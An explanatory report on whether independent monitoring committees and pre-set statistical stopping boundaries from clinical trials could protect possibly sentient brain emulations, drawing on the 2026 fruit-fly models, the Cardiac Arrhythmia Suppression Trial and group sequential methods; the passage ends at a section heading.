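# Independent monitoring committees and pre-set stopping rules for brain emulation experiments

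## What a brain emulation run is and what a trial committee does

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to reproduce how a particular brain works by copying its internal mechanisms, not only its behaviour. Researchers have built rough emulations for a worm, a young fish and a fruit fly, and some hope to emulate a mouse brain and eventually a human one. An emulation good enough to do what a brain does might also feel what an animal feels, including pain, so an experiment could hurt it. In medical trials, an independent committee can protect participants by reviewing results as they come in and recommending that the trial stop, guided by limits the organisers set before the first patient enrolled. The question is whether the same arrangement could also protect an emulated animal or person.

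### Building and running an emulation

Two models can behave alike but work differently inside. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) illustrates this with two weather models. One extrapolates from the temperature and rain of previous days, while the other computes atmospheric currents. Their forecasts for tomorrow may be equally good, but only the second has parts that correspond to parts of the real system, so it should cope better with conditions nobody has recorded. An emulation is a mechanistic model of this second kind. HHMI Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a fly model fitted only to behaviour. Researchers trained an artificial neural network on the movements of real flies until it could steer a simulated body in the same way. The virtual fly walks and flies convincingly, but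 its network was not copied from a real fly.

Building an emulation starts with a dead brain. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people slowly correct its mistakes. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the human labour behind the newest fly map at 44 years. The result is a connectome, a record of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another). One can write it as a table A, in which the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if the connection is inhibitory.

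A connectome is only a diagram until somebody specifies how the neurons behave. Most fly models use the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which has a single changing quantity, a voltage. Excitatory input raises the voltage, inhibitory input lowers it, and without input it drifts back to a resting level. When it reaches a threshold the neuron fires, and after a short delay the voltage of each neuron downstream moves by an amount

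w_ij = g × A_ij

where g converts a count of synapses into a strength. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes how little else went into the best-known whole-brain fly model, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Every neuron had the same resting voltage, threshold, time constant and delay, and g was one number for the entire brain, which the team found by trial and error. This is very crude, and it worked better than one might expect. When the team switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to neurons that real flies need in order to start feeding.

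The last step is to attach a body, so that the model's output changes its next input. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu now works, did this for the fly and released a video in March 2026. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the loop. Contact with virtual sugar activates the model's taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The brain model, with about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections, then computes 15 milliseconds of response. The program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body, including two for steering, one for forward speed and a few for grooming. Controllers turn those readings into leg movements, the simulated body moves for 15 milliseconds, and the cycle repeats.

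A run is one continuous execution of an emulation from a given starting state. The state at any instant is a finite set of numbers: the voltages, the signals still in transit, and any connection strengths that the run has altered. Operators can save these numbers as a snapshot, then use it to resume the run or start any number of copies. They can therefore stop a run in two ways that have no counterpart for a patient. Halting a run means suspending it with its state saved, and ending it means halting it with no intention of resuming. The computer's contents may be identical in both cases, because the difference is what the operators intend to do later.

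### The flies of 2026

Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross presented the video as a copy of a biological brain making a body move, according to Futurism. Eon's technical account claims much less. The engineers set the links between brain and body by hand, the model's visual activity hardly affects what the fly does, and the walking comes from controllers that others had already trained to imitate real flies. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that in a living fly some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do that work, and the Eon model has none of them. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon joined the pieces with deep reinforcement learning (training a network by trial, error and reward). This does not match Eon's description, but on either account the gait did not come from the connectome. Shiu told The Transmitter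 it was fair to call the result "not a full blown copy of a fly".

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington study, shows how far such a result can mislead. The team attached the connectome of a roundworm, with all 302 of its neurons, to a simulated fly body. They fed signals from the fly's joints into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, then trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The simulated body walked like a fly, with realistic joint angles and leg coordination, because all the learning had happened in the added network. The team judged that a randomly wired network could have replaced the worm's connectome just as well.

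This matters for anyone monitoring an emulation for suffering. If a trained interface can make a worm's wiring walk like a fly, it could presumably also make a model limp or struggle like an injured animal when nothing of the sort is happening inside, or make a model walk normally despite real distress. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes mind uploading and to which Linssen and Koene belong, similarly argues that validating an emulation's accuracy requires testing whether its internal dynamics reproduce known biological patterns, and that outputs alone are not enough.

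In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in *A connectomics milestone* that Google, the Janelia Research Campus and their partners had mapped the complete wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. The map has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Three days later a software engineer, Alex Wormuth, presented a model built on it that plays the shooting game Doom. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), each frame of the game stimulates 3,335 visual neurons that respond to brightness and 811 that respond to colour, and the program translates the resulting activity into turns, steps and shots. When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells called PPL101 "as reinforcement", in Wormuth's words, quoted in Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit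 Fly's Brain* (2026). The Russian games site PlayGround.ru adds, in *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, that each such pulse alters the strength of almost 4,200 connections in the fly's memory centre. It also reports Wormuth's warning that there is no evidence the model learns to survive longer, and that an earlier version failed tests of conditioning. Infobae reported that the character was still dying after thousands of rounds.

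Wormuth also built a fly that trades cryptocurrency. Profits trigger a signal tied to 15 cells, and losses stimulate two cells linked to aversive responses, according to Infobae's *Una copia digital del cerebro de una mosca ya juega Doom* (2026). Jessica Paquette, another developer, used AI-written code to connect the map to Super Mario 64, where her Mario mostly jumped into a wall. The map carries an open licence, and a modern laptop can comfortably run an insect-sized brain, according to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. These people did not need a laboratory and, as far as anyone has reported, did not need permission.

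Some onlookers were uneasy, and Mineault mentions one who thought the hobbyists were torturing a virtual fly. He replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". He says that most of the demonstrations whose source he could find do not close the loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly, for example, had trained so heavily on a single track that it made little use of what it saw. Other projects put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, which makes the connectome irrelevant.

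The models' omissions give him a good deal of support. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but leaves out how much current each one passes, how long the signal takes and the electrical properties of the cells. Eon concedes that its fly largely lacks learning, hormones and internal state, so the model has no proper equivalent of hunger or arousal. If a fly can be in distress at all, distress is probably a state of roughly that kind, a lasting change in how the whole animal responds. So there is decent reason to think that the 2026 models lack the mechanisms for distress, even if real insects have them. This isn't proof, since there is no agreed test for consciousness in a fly, let alone in a model of one. Braathen, in *Trym Braathen's Quick takes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, leaned towards thinking that Eon's fly could feel pleasure and pain, then became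 much less confident after reading how the company had made it.

Emulating a mouse brain is much further off. It has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly's. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, also by Schons, lists only models of regions, such as 50,000 neurons from a column of the visual cortex, and no whole-brain model appears to have followed. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take up to 17 years and cost $7–21 billion in human proofreading alone. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million, thanks to better tracing software and new ways of labelling neurons. In March, Eon announced that it meant to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That looks very optimistic given Schons's estimate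 of five years for the map alone. A 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China had as many neurons as a human brain, but its makers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan a million times too coarse to show a cell.

### Trials and their monitoring committees

In a clinical trial, researchers give a treatment to some participants and a placebo or the usual care to others, normally assigned by chance, and compare the outcomes. A company or public agency, called the sponsor, is responsible for the trial. The investigators, mostly doctors, enrol the participants and look after them, often without knowing who is receiving what. Participants join over months or years, so partial results exist long before the planned end. An analysis of these partial results is called an interim analysis. Someone should review it, because the treatment may be killing people. The sponsor and the investigators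 are poorly suited to do this, because the sponsor may have a financial stake in the result, and a doctor who has seen early figures may start steering patients towards the treatment that seems to be working better.

Large trials often have a data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, review their interim results. The practice developed in large American trials in the 1960s. The members are independent experts, usually clinicians who know the disease and at least one statistician. They see the results for each group, which almost no one else does, and recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. The sponsor normally makes the final decision. Before results arrive, the parties agree on a charter that sets the committee's membership, powers, meetings and guidance on stopping. That guidance commonly includes a stopping boundary, a limit that the interim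 results must cross before the committee recommends stopping, such as a given excess of deaths in the treated group at the second interim review. The boundary informs the members' judgement and does not usually replace it.

Suppose a better mouse emulation arrives, and a laboratory wants to use it for the work Schons has in mind, such as finding which brain areas a psychiatric treatment should target. That could mean putting the emulation into something like depression or fear and keeping it there. A committee outside the laboratory could watch the run and apply a rule, fixed in advance, for when to halt it. The rule would need a distress marker, a measurable feature of the emulation's activity or behaviour that the committee takes as a sign of suffering. The Doom fly shows why such a marker is hard to choose. Its program stimulates the two PPL101 cells as a punishment, which makes their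 activity seem an obvious candidate, but a rule that counted their firing would halt the run after a few hits, even though hardly anyone who has looked into that model thinks there is anything in it to protect. A rule based on how the fly moves would fail for the reason the digital sphinx illustrates.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a trial committee with stopping boundaries to oversee an emulation. The closest published ideas concern accuracy. Linssen and Koene call for legal and ethical standards with a minimum set of tests of how faithful a model is, and Eon says it is drafting a framework for specifying fidelity. Anders Sandberg, who writes on the ethics of emulation, has proposed that experimenters treat an emulated animal as though it had the mental life of the original, but his rule does not provide for a committee. Any case for a committee therefore has to draw on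 medicine for when to stop a run, and on people who build or write about emulations for what might suffer. The steps connecting the two are inferences that nobody has yet tested on a real run.

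## The case for an independent monitoring committee

A trial can ethically begin only while informed doctors do not know which of its treatments is better, a state called equipoise. The results can end that uncertainty long before the trial is due to finish. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman (2006) call early review of the results a moral obligation on everyone involved in their collection of case histories, *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*.

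Trialists argue that the people running a trial are the wrong people to judge its results. The sponsor has a financial stake, and the doctor leading the trial may have built a career on the theory behind the drug. Either can judge badly without being dishonest. Early results rest on a handful of deaths, so someone who hopes the drug works can nearly always attribute a bad trend to chance. The same person may take a good trend as proof and want to stop the trial and announce the result. The first mistake harms patients in the trial and the second harms later patients.

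Looking at interim results can also damage the trial itself. If word gets round that the drug seems to be failing, doctors may stop enrolling patients, and patients may stop taking their pills or drop out. The trial may then never give a clear answer, and everyone in it will have taken a risk for nothing. *Data monitoring committees* (Fleming, DeMets and colleagues, 2017), a paper from a panel of academics, company staff and regulators, adds that a sponsor who has seen the results can no longer change the trial credibly. Trials sometimes need to change halfway, for example because outside evidence points to a better main outcome, but a sponsor who knows the interim results will usually know whether the change makes success more likely.

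At a public meeting of the FDA, the US medicines regulator, a speaker described a trial from around 1990 of HA-1A, an antibody for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). With two-thirds of the data in, the company's vice president for research and development attended the monitoring committee's closed session and saw the results. The committee's chair was also president of the firm that the company paid to do the statistics. The company afterwards sent the FDA a revised plan for analysing the trial. The new plan may have been reasonable, but nobody outside the company could be sure.

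An outside committee would be needed even if every sponsor and investigator were honest, because honest people can't forget results they have seen. Public agencies have the same problem. They have no drug to sell, but Fleming and colleagues report that many trial experts want agency staff out of the room too when results are discussed, since an agency that designed and funded a trial has an intellectual stake in it.

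One objection is that the people furthest from a trial may know least about it. DeMets and colleagues largely accept this, and would let an expert from an investigator's own university serve if nobody better is available. A second weakness is that the evidence consists of case histories and long experience rather than a comparison of trials with and without committees, and much of it comes from committee members.

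### From the Greenberg report to present practice

The Coronary Drug Project began enrolling heart-attack survivors in 1965. It compared five drugs that alter blood fats with a placebo in 8,341 people at 53 sites, and had a Policy Board of senior scientists who took no part in the trial. The US National Heart Institute was unsure how to oversee such a large trial, and in 1967 it commissioned a report from a group under Bernard Greenberg. According to DeMets and colleagues, the group called a board of senior experts who contributed no data to the study "almost essential". It also wanted the institute to be able to end a study early, but only if consultants recommended it.

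The Greenberg report gave three possible grounds for ending a study early: the data have already answered the question, the study can't achieve its aims, or scientific developments have made it outdated. The report didn't list harm to participants separately, although evidence that a drug kills people would presumably fall under the first ground.

The project's investigators could still see outcome data as they came in. In April 1968 the Policy Board recommended ending this and having a Safety Monitoring Committee review the data instead. Its first members were mostly insiders: staff of the institute and the data centre, the chair of the trial's steering committee, the director of the centre that read the electrocardiograms, and one outside statistician. More outsiders joined later, so keeping the results from the investigators came before independence in the modern sense. According to 2016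 teaching slides from the University of Washington, government cancer trials began using committees in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and their use in industry trials has grown since 1990.

Besides clinicians and statisticians, a committee now often includes an ethicist or a patient advocate. Members disclose shareholdings, consulting work and patents. DeMets and colleagues consider experience most important and want at least some members to have served on a committee before. Fleming and colleagues cite an unpublished survey in which only 8% of members had received any training. Although members are meant to be independent, the sponsor usually recruits and pays them. Fleming's panel suggests that the academics leading the trial could recruit them instead.

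### One meeting, step by step

The US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS) publishes the procedure for its monitoring committees. Each committee first meets before anyone enrols. It reviews the protocol, consent form, interim analysis plan and stopping rules, and can ask for changes to any of them. It then typically meets every six months and reviews safety at least once a year.

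At least two weeks before a meeting, an independent statistician with no other role in the trial prepares a report in two parts. The open part gives enrolment, missing data and side effects for all participants together. The closed part compares the treatment groups, including on the trial's main outcome if an interim analysis is due. This statistician often works at the same centre as the trial's ordinary statistician, so NINDS requires a firewall between the two. They may work closely until the first interim report. From then on, the independent statistician must be able to examine any data at any time without alerting the trial's leaders. Fleming and colleagues explain that if the statistician has to ask the sponsor for an extra table, the sponsor could take the request as a hint that the committee has seen something.

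The lead investigators and some of the institute's staff attend the open session. They discuss recruitment, data quality and whether the trial is following its protocol, and they answer the committee's questions. They do not see results by group.

The investigators leave for the closed session. The members then review the comparison between groups, with the independent statistician there to explain it if the chair wishes. At NINDS a liaison from the institute also stays, the kind of arrangement many of the experts in Fleming's account warn against. DeMets and colleagues describe a further executive session, for voting members and perhaps a secretary, when the committee has something contentious to settle. Fleming's panel prefers to open the meeting with a closed session, so that the members agree on their concerns before they meet the investigators.

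Some charters require the committee to reach its view by formal vote. The panel thinks this is a mistake, and that the chair should lead the members to a consensus through discussion, which in its experience nearly always works. A vote does have the advantage of putting dissent on record.

At NINDS, the committee gives the lead investigator a spoken report on performance and safety, but must not hint at how the groups compare. The chair then sends minutes and recommendations to the institute, where the director of clinical research decides whether to accept them. People disagree about whether a sponsor should make that final decision. If the trial is to end early, the institute and the committee first agree on how to tell the investigators, the ethics boards and the participants.

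### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Some people who survive a heart attack develop frequent extra heartbeats, and their risk of dying is about four times that of other survivors. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats very well. US regulators had approved two of them, encainide and flecainide, but not yet a third, moricizine. Earlier trials had not shown that suppressing the beats saved lives, as DeMets and Friedman point out in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, but many doctors were already prescribing the drugs because it seemed obvious that it would.

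The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the Heart Institute's successor, set out to test the belief in 4,400 patients. Each patient first took one or more of the drugs without blinding. Those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% were then randomly assigned to either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo. The investigators planned to test only whether the drugs reduced sudden deaths. They doubted that any committee would let a trial run long enough to prove harm.

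The committee first met in March 1987, three months before enrolment began. It asked for stronger evidence of benefit than the investigators had planned, and it added a stopping boundary for harm, which none of the members expected to need. They called this boundary advisory because they wanted to be able to use their own judgement. At their second meeting, before there were any outcomes to see, they also decided to look at the results under code names, which they thought would keep them objective, though they could break the code whenever they wished.

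In September 1988 the statisticians showed the committee results for 1,147 patients. There had been 3 sudden deaths among the 576 people on "Drug X" and 19 among the 571 on "Drug Y". One of these was the placebo, but the members did not know which, so the drugs were either preventing many deaths or causing them. If the two groups had faced the same risk, a split this uneven would have occurred by chance less than once in a thousand times. But the 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number expected over the whole trial, which was meant to assess long-term use. The committee made no recommendation, chose not to find out which drug was the placebo, and planned to meet again in six months.

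The trial's coordinating centre tallied the results every month. In late January 1989 it told the sponsor that the gap had widened, and on 13 February the sponsor's staff saw the results with the groups named. The committee learned which group was which in a conference call on 2 March. It did not stop the trial immediately, but asked the staff to verify the treatment codes and search the clinics for unreported deaths.

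When the committee met in mid-April, about 15% of the expected events had occurred. The earlier figures held up, and the results had crossed the boundary for harm. The committee recommended dropping encainide and flecainide. Few patients were taking moricizine and its results were slightly favourable, so the trial of that drug continued. The recommendation reached the sponsor the same day and the investigators the next. Regulators in the United States, Canada and Sweden heard immediately, and the public soon after, because many people outside the trial were taking the same drugs.

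| Stage | What the figures count | On the drugs | On placebo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 1988, as the committee saw them | Sudden deaths, all three drugs | 19 of 571 | 3 of 576 |
| September 1988, with late reports added | Sudden deaths, all three drugs | 22 | 10 |
| April 1989 | Deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia, encainide and flecainide | 33 of 730 | 9 of 725 |
| April 1989 | Deaths from any cause, encainide and flecainide | 56 of 730 | 22 of 725 |
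| Final count | All deaths and cardiac arrests, encainide and flecainide | 63 of 755 | 26 of 743 |

The April percentages, in the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), were 7.7% dead on the drugs against 3.0% on placebo.

The second row of the table shows the risk of stopping a trial too early. Once the late reports came in, the September split was 22 to 10, which chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. DeMets and Friedman note that the original figures would have crossed the boundary for harm, but the corrected ones would not. If a committee had stopped the trial in September, the evidence for its decision would have weakened within weeks.

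The committee still seems to have been wrong to stay blinded. At least eleven more people on the drugs died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest between September and April. If the members had known in September that Drug Y was the real treatment, they might reasonably have let the trial continue, but it is hard to believe they would have waited six months to look again. Fleming's panel, which included DeMets, later judged this kind of blinding "counterproductive" and possibly dangerous. NINDS now strongly recommends that members know from the start which group is which, though it lets them choose otherwise.

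The case also supports independence less clearly than it first appears to. The coordinating centre noticed the widening gap through frequent counts, and the sponsor saw the unblinded results more than two weeks before the committee did. The committee contributed the boundary it had set two years earlier, the insistence on checking, and a decision that no one could attribute to self-interest. The sponsor was a public agency with nothing to sell, and a company whose own drug was failing might have been slower to alert the committee.

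Testing of moricizine continued for two more years. The committee had the opening phase redesigned so that it also included a placebo group. By July 1991 there had been 15 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo within the first two weeks of treatment, and the chance that the main study would show a benefit had fallen below 10%, so the committee recommended stopping the trial.

The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), shows that monitoring signs can miss serious harm. Non-fatal problems such as fainting, angina and heart failure were equally common in both groups, so a committee watching only for those would have seen nothing wrong. The extra heartbeats that had been treated as the sign of danger had gone away in the patients who were dying.

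### Current rules, and when no committee is needed

American law requires a data monitoring committee only for emergency research on people who cannot consent, such as unconscious patients, according to *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024), a comparison of the FDA's texts by the law firm King & Spalding. For other trials the FDA only advises, and its 2006 guidance recommends committees mainly when participants risk death or serious illness. The international good-practice standard for trials, ICH E6(R3), likewise lets sponsors set up a committee but does not require one for every trial.

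In February 2024, the FDA proposed replacing its 2006 guidance with *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which was still a draft in July 2026. The draft would extend the advice to trials with vulnerable participants, trials in fields where doctors have little experience, and some trials with no control group. Committees would see results on benefit as well as safety, because a side effect that is acceptable in a drug that works may not be acceptable in one that doesn't. The FDA also accepts that stopping a trial for harm can require less evidence than stopping it for benefit. It suggests adding an ethicist to the committee when a trial might pose unusually high risks.

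Most studies don't need a full committee, and NINDS sets out four levels of monitoring. The institute requires a full committee, whose members it appoints, for large, late-stage (phase 3) trials. It may also require one for earlier trials that are risky, involve vulnerable people or use controversial treatments. Single-centre trials of moderate risk have a smaller study monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and a statistician. The lead investigator appoints its members in consultation with the institute, and they may work at the investigator's institution if they have no part in the study. A simpler trial with lower risk needs only one independent doctor to monitor it. When the risk is minimal, or the trial tests a single treatment at a single site, the investigator and the local ethics board may monitor it themselves.

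The investigator proposes a level, but the institute's staff choose it and can insist on a higher one. This seems to me the part of the scheme most worth copying, because investigators don't decide how much scrutiny their own studies need.

### What an emulation laboratory could adopt now

What follows is inference from clinical trials to emulations. The easiest practice to transfer is keeping the people who want a result separate from the people who judge the harm, because this requires no statistics or theory of consciousness. Researchers who have spent years building a mouse emulation, and want to study depression in it, would have a strong incentive to interpret an alarming pattern of activity as noise.

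Emulation may even make the conflict of interest worse. A drug company gains from one claim, that its drug works. An emulation company gains from telling investors that its model is a faithful copy, and from telling people who ask about welfare that nothing in the model can suffer. Both claims could be honest and even true. But an outside committee could hold the company to a single account of its model, which the laboratory's own staff would find hard to do.

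The arrhythmia committee had its boundary for harm in place before the first patient enrolled, and a committee for an emulation would likewise meet to set one before the first run. Giving an independent analyst access to all the data would probably be easier than in medicine, because a program can log the whole state of a run as it happens, with no late reports from clinics. Somebody would still have to decide which of the logged data are meaningful.

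The graded levels are a sensible answer to the fear that hobbyists would need a committee to make an emulated fly play Doom, since on present evidence those models belong at the lowest level. A mouse emulation that its makers deliberately keep in something like fear belongs near the top. The legal rule on consent supports this, because American law requires a committee specifically when the subject can't agree to take part, and an emulated animal never could. It also couldn't quit or complain to its own doctor, as a patient can, so the committee might be its only protection.

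A committee that meets twice a year would be useless for a run that lasts an afternoon. Very short clinical trials pose a milder version of this problem, and the FDA's draft asks their sponsors to arrange for quick review. Unlike a hospital, a laboratory can halt the run automatically at the first warning, save a snapshot and let the committee take its time, provided that halting is itself harmless. One standing committee could cover all of a laboratory's runs, as some committees already cover a series of trials.

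The lesson about extra heartbeats applies almost unchanged. If a laboratory adjusted its model until the distress marker disappeared, it might have removed the distress or only the sign of it, and no one could tell which from the marker.

NINDS can insist on a committee for a clinical trial because it pays for the trial, and the FDA has influence because a company needs its approval to sell the drug. No agency appears to have comparable leverage over a company that emulates a brain with its own money, let alone over a programmer with a laptop.

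## How stopping boundaries are set and calculated

A stopping boundary specifies how large a difference the early results must show before the committee acts on them. If the boundary is too low, the committee will eventually stop a trial because of a chance result, and if it is too high, patients will keep taking a drug that is killing them. Statisticians developed the standard methods mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly to stop trials early when a drug works. An emulation laboratory that wants to detect suffering can use the same calculations but should be cautious about adopting the default settings.

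### Why repeated looks mislead

Most of the methods use Z, the observed difference between two groups divided by the difference that chance alone would typically produce. In a trial published in 1994, doctors in France and the United States gave pregnant women with HIV either the drug AZT or a placebo, to see whether AZT protected their babies. They planned for 636 mothers and babies. When they had results for 363 babies, 13 in the AZT group and 40 in the placebo group had HIV. With 53 infections across two groups of about equal size, chance would typically produce a difference of about 7. The actual difference was 27, so Z was about 4. SISCER's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), the notes for a University of Washington summer course, gives the exact value as 4.03.

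If a drug does nothing, a researcher who analyses the data once and announces an effect whenever Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96 has a 5% chance of a false positive. In 1969 the statistician Peter Armitage and two colleagues calculated how that chance changes when the researcher repeats the test as the data come in.

| Equally spaced looks at the 5% level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
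| False-positive rate | 5% | 8.3% | 10.7% | 14.2% | 19.3% | 24.8% |

Each look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. If there were no real effect, testing five separate trials once each at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% of the time. Five looks at one trial raise the rate less, because each look includes all the data from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree. But the rate keeps rising with more looks, and a researcher who never stopped looking would be certain to see a false positive eventually.

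Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a useless treatment, in which patients in both groups had a 30% chance of getting better. Anyone using the plain 5% test would have stopped the trial a fifth of the way through. Later, with 143 patients in each group, 45 had got better in one group and 29 in the other, which again passed the test (p = 0.042, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time). At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were much larger and the result no longer passed the test (p = 0.212).

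False alarms would be a far worse problem for an emulation, because a program can check one constantly. If a program tested Eon's fly model for distress at every 15-millisecond step, it would run 240,000 tests in an hour of simulated time. With a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test, at least one false alarm would be almost certain.

### Three boundaries for five looks

The solution is to require a larger Z at each look, so that the total chance of crossing a limit during the trial is 5%. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same limit at every look. For five looks, that limit is 2.41. Because the looks partly overlap, it lies between 1.96, which would be enough if every look gave the same answer, and about 2.57, which five unrelated looks would need.

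Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming suggested in 1979 a limit that starts very high and falls. Their reasoning is easiest to follow if each fifth of the trial has its own Z, calculated from that fifth of the patients alone. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, give the relation between these and the overall value after k fifths:

Z(k) = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_k) / √k

O'Brien and Fleming used the same limit at every look for the running total in the brackets. With five looks, that limit is 4.56. Dividing it by √k gives limits for Z of 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. Early in the trial few batches have come in, so the total can reach the limit only if the results are extreme. At the first look, a useless drug would cross it about five times in a million.

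The third method is older and cruder. John Haybittle in 1971, and later Richard Peto and colleagues, used a very high Z limit, such as 3, for every interim look and the ordinary 1.96 at the end. A useless drug gives a Z beyond 3 only 0.27% of the time at each look, so four interim looks can add at most about 1.1 percentage points to the 5% false positive rate.

| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (final) |
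| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Pocock | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 |
| Haybittle-Peto | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.96 |

The Haybittle-Peto method works for any outcome and any timing of the looks. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), a guide to reporting trials, quotes a report of a trial whose investigators looked at the data about once a year under this rule and made no correction to their final results. The method's drawback is that the limit drops suddenly at the last look. If Z is 2.9 at the fourth look, the trial continues, and if Z then falls to 2.0 at the last look, the investigators announce success even though the evidence has weakened. According to SISCER, the O'Brien-Fleming limits fall as steeply as possible without allowing this.

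Pocock's limits make it easier to stop early but harder to succeed at the final analysis, where a Z of 2.3 counts as a failure, so investigators have to enrol more people. In an example from SISCER, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect needs 165 people per group with no interim looks. With four looks, it needs 168 under O'Brien-Fleming limits and 195 under Pocock's. Pocock himself recommends against his own method. *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials* (2025) similarly finds that O'Brien-Fleming limits require markedly fewer extra participants, and that most of the increase under both designs comes with the first few looks.

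Most trials use something like the O'Brien-Fleming limits. One reason, given in *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs* (2025), is that a company that stops a trial early has little data on side effects, and a very large benefit makes up for some of the missing information.

These are good reasons for being slow to declare that a drug works, but poor ones for being slow to conclude that something is suffering. Under O'Brien-Fleming limits, a laboratory could see a Z of 4 for distress at the first of five looks and continue the experiment. A flat limit like Pocock's, or one that is easier to cross at the start, would suit a harm rule for emulations better, since the laboratory presumably cares less about needing a few more runs.

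### Spending the error as information arrives

The original Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming methods assume that the number of looks is fixed in advance and that the looks are equally spaced, but real committees meet when their members are available. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial compared propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 people in the late 1970s and early 1980s. It scheduled seven looks and used O'Brien-Fleming limits. Z came close to the limit at the fifth look, and at the sixth it was 2.82 against a limit of 2.23. After a long discussion, the committee recommended stopping the trial nearly a year early.

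Critics pointed out afterwards that the numbers of deaths between meetings had not been equal, as the method assumed. They also asked what the limit would have been if the committee had decided to meet again a month later. This was a real gap, and Gordon Lan and David DeMets filled it in 1983. They treated the permitted false-positive rate as a budget that the committee spends gradually, and measured progress by the information fraction t, the share of the trial's planned information already in hand. In a trial that counts deaths, t is the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end. A spending function then fixes how much of the budget, α, the committee may have used by any given t. DeMets and Lan give the two usual choices:

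O'Brien-Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

Pocock type: α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that Z falls below x when there is no real effect, and z is the value that Z exceeds with probability α/2 in that case. Both functions are 0 at the start and reach α at the end. Trials commonly allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly declaring a benefit and a separate 2.5% for harm. For α = 0.025, z is 2.2414. A two-sided version in *A studentized permutation test in group sequential designs* (2024) is equivalent, with the two allowances added together.

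SISCER works through a trial that expects 200 deaths. Suppose its committee had meant to look after 50 and 100 deaths, but the meetings slipped and it looks after 58 and 110. At the first meeting t = 58/200 = 0.29, and with the O'Brien-Fleming type

α(0.29) = 2 − 2Φ(2.2414/√0.29) = 2 − 2Φ(4.162) = 0.0000315

The committee may spend about 3 parts in 100,000 at the first meeting, which corresponds to a Z of 4.00. At the second meeting, t = 0.55 and the total allowance has grown to 0.0025. The statistician uses a computer to find the limit that makes the chance of crossing at either meeting equal to 0.0025, and the result is 2.81. If the trial runs to its end, the last limit is 1.97, barely above the ordinary 1.96. The Pocock type would have allowed 0.0101 at the first meeting, with a limit of only 2.32.

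Only the spending function has to be fixed in advance, not the number or dates of the looks. A committee could exploit this by scheduling extra looks when the results get close to the limit. DeMets and Lan report that with the usual functions this does little harm, even if the committee more than doubles the frequency of its looks after seeing a strong trend. One group found that deliberately abusing a spending function as much as possible could double the error rate, but that with the common functions even the most calculated timing did no more harm than unlucky timing could.

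The method needs a planned total, because t cannot be calculated without one. The statisticians of the arrhythmia trial had to cut their estimate of the final number of events from 425 to 300 partway through. A laboratory that intends to keep running an emulation for as long as it is useful has no total to estimate. A newer family of methods needs no planned total, because it keeps a running score that remains valid however often anyone checks it. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) compares these methods with the older limits, and the ten-run example below includes a running score.

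### Limits for harm

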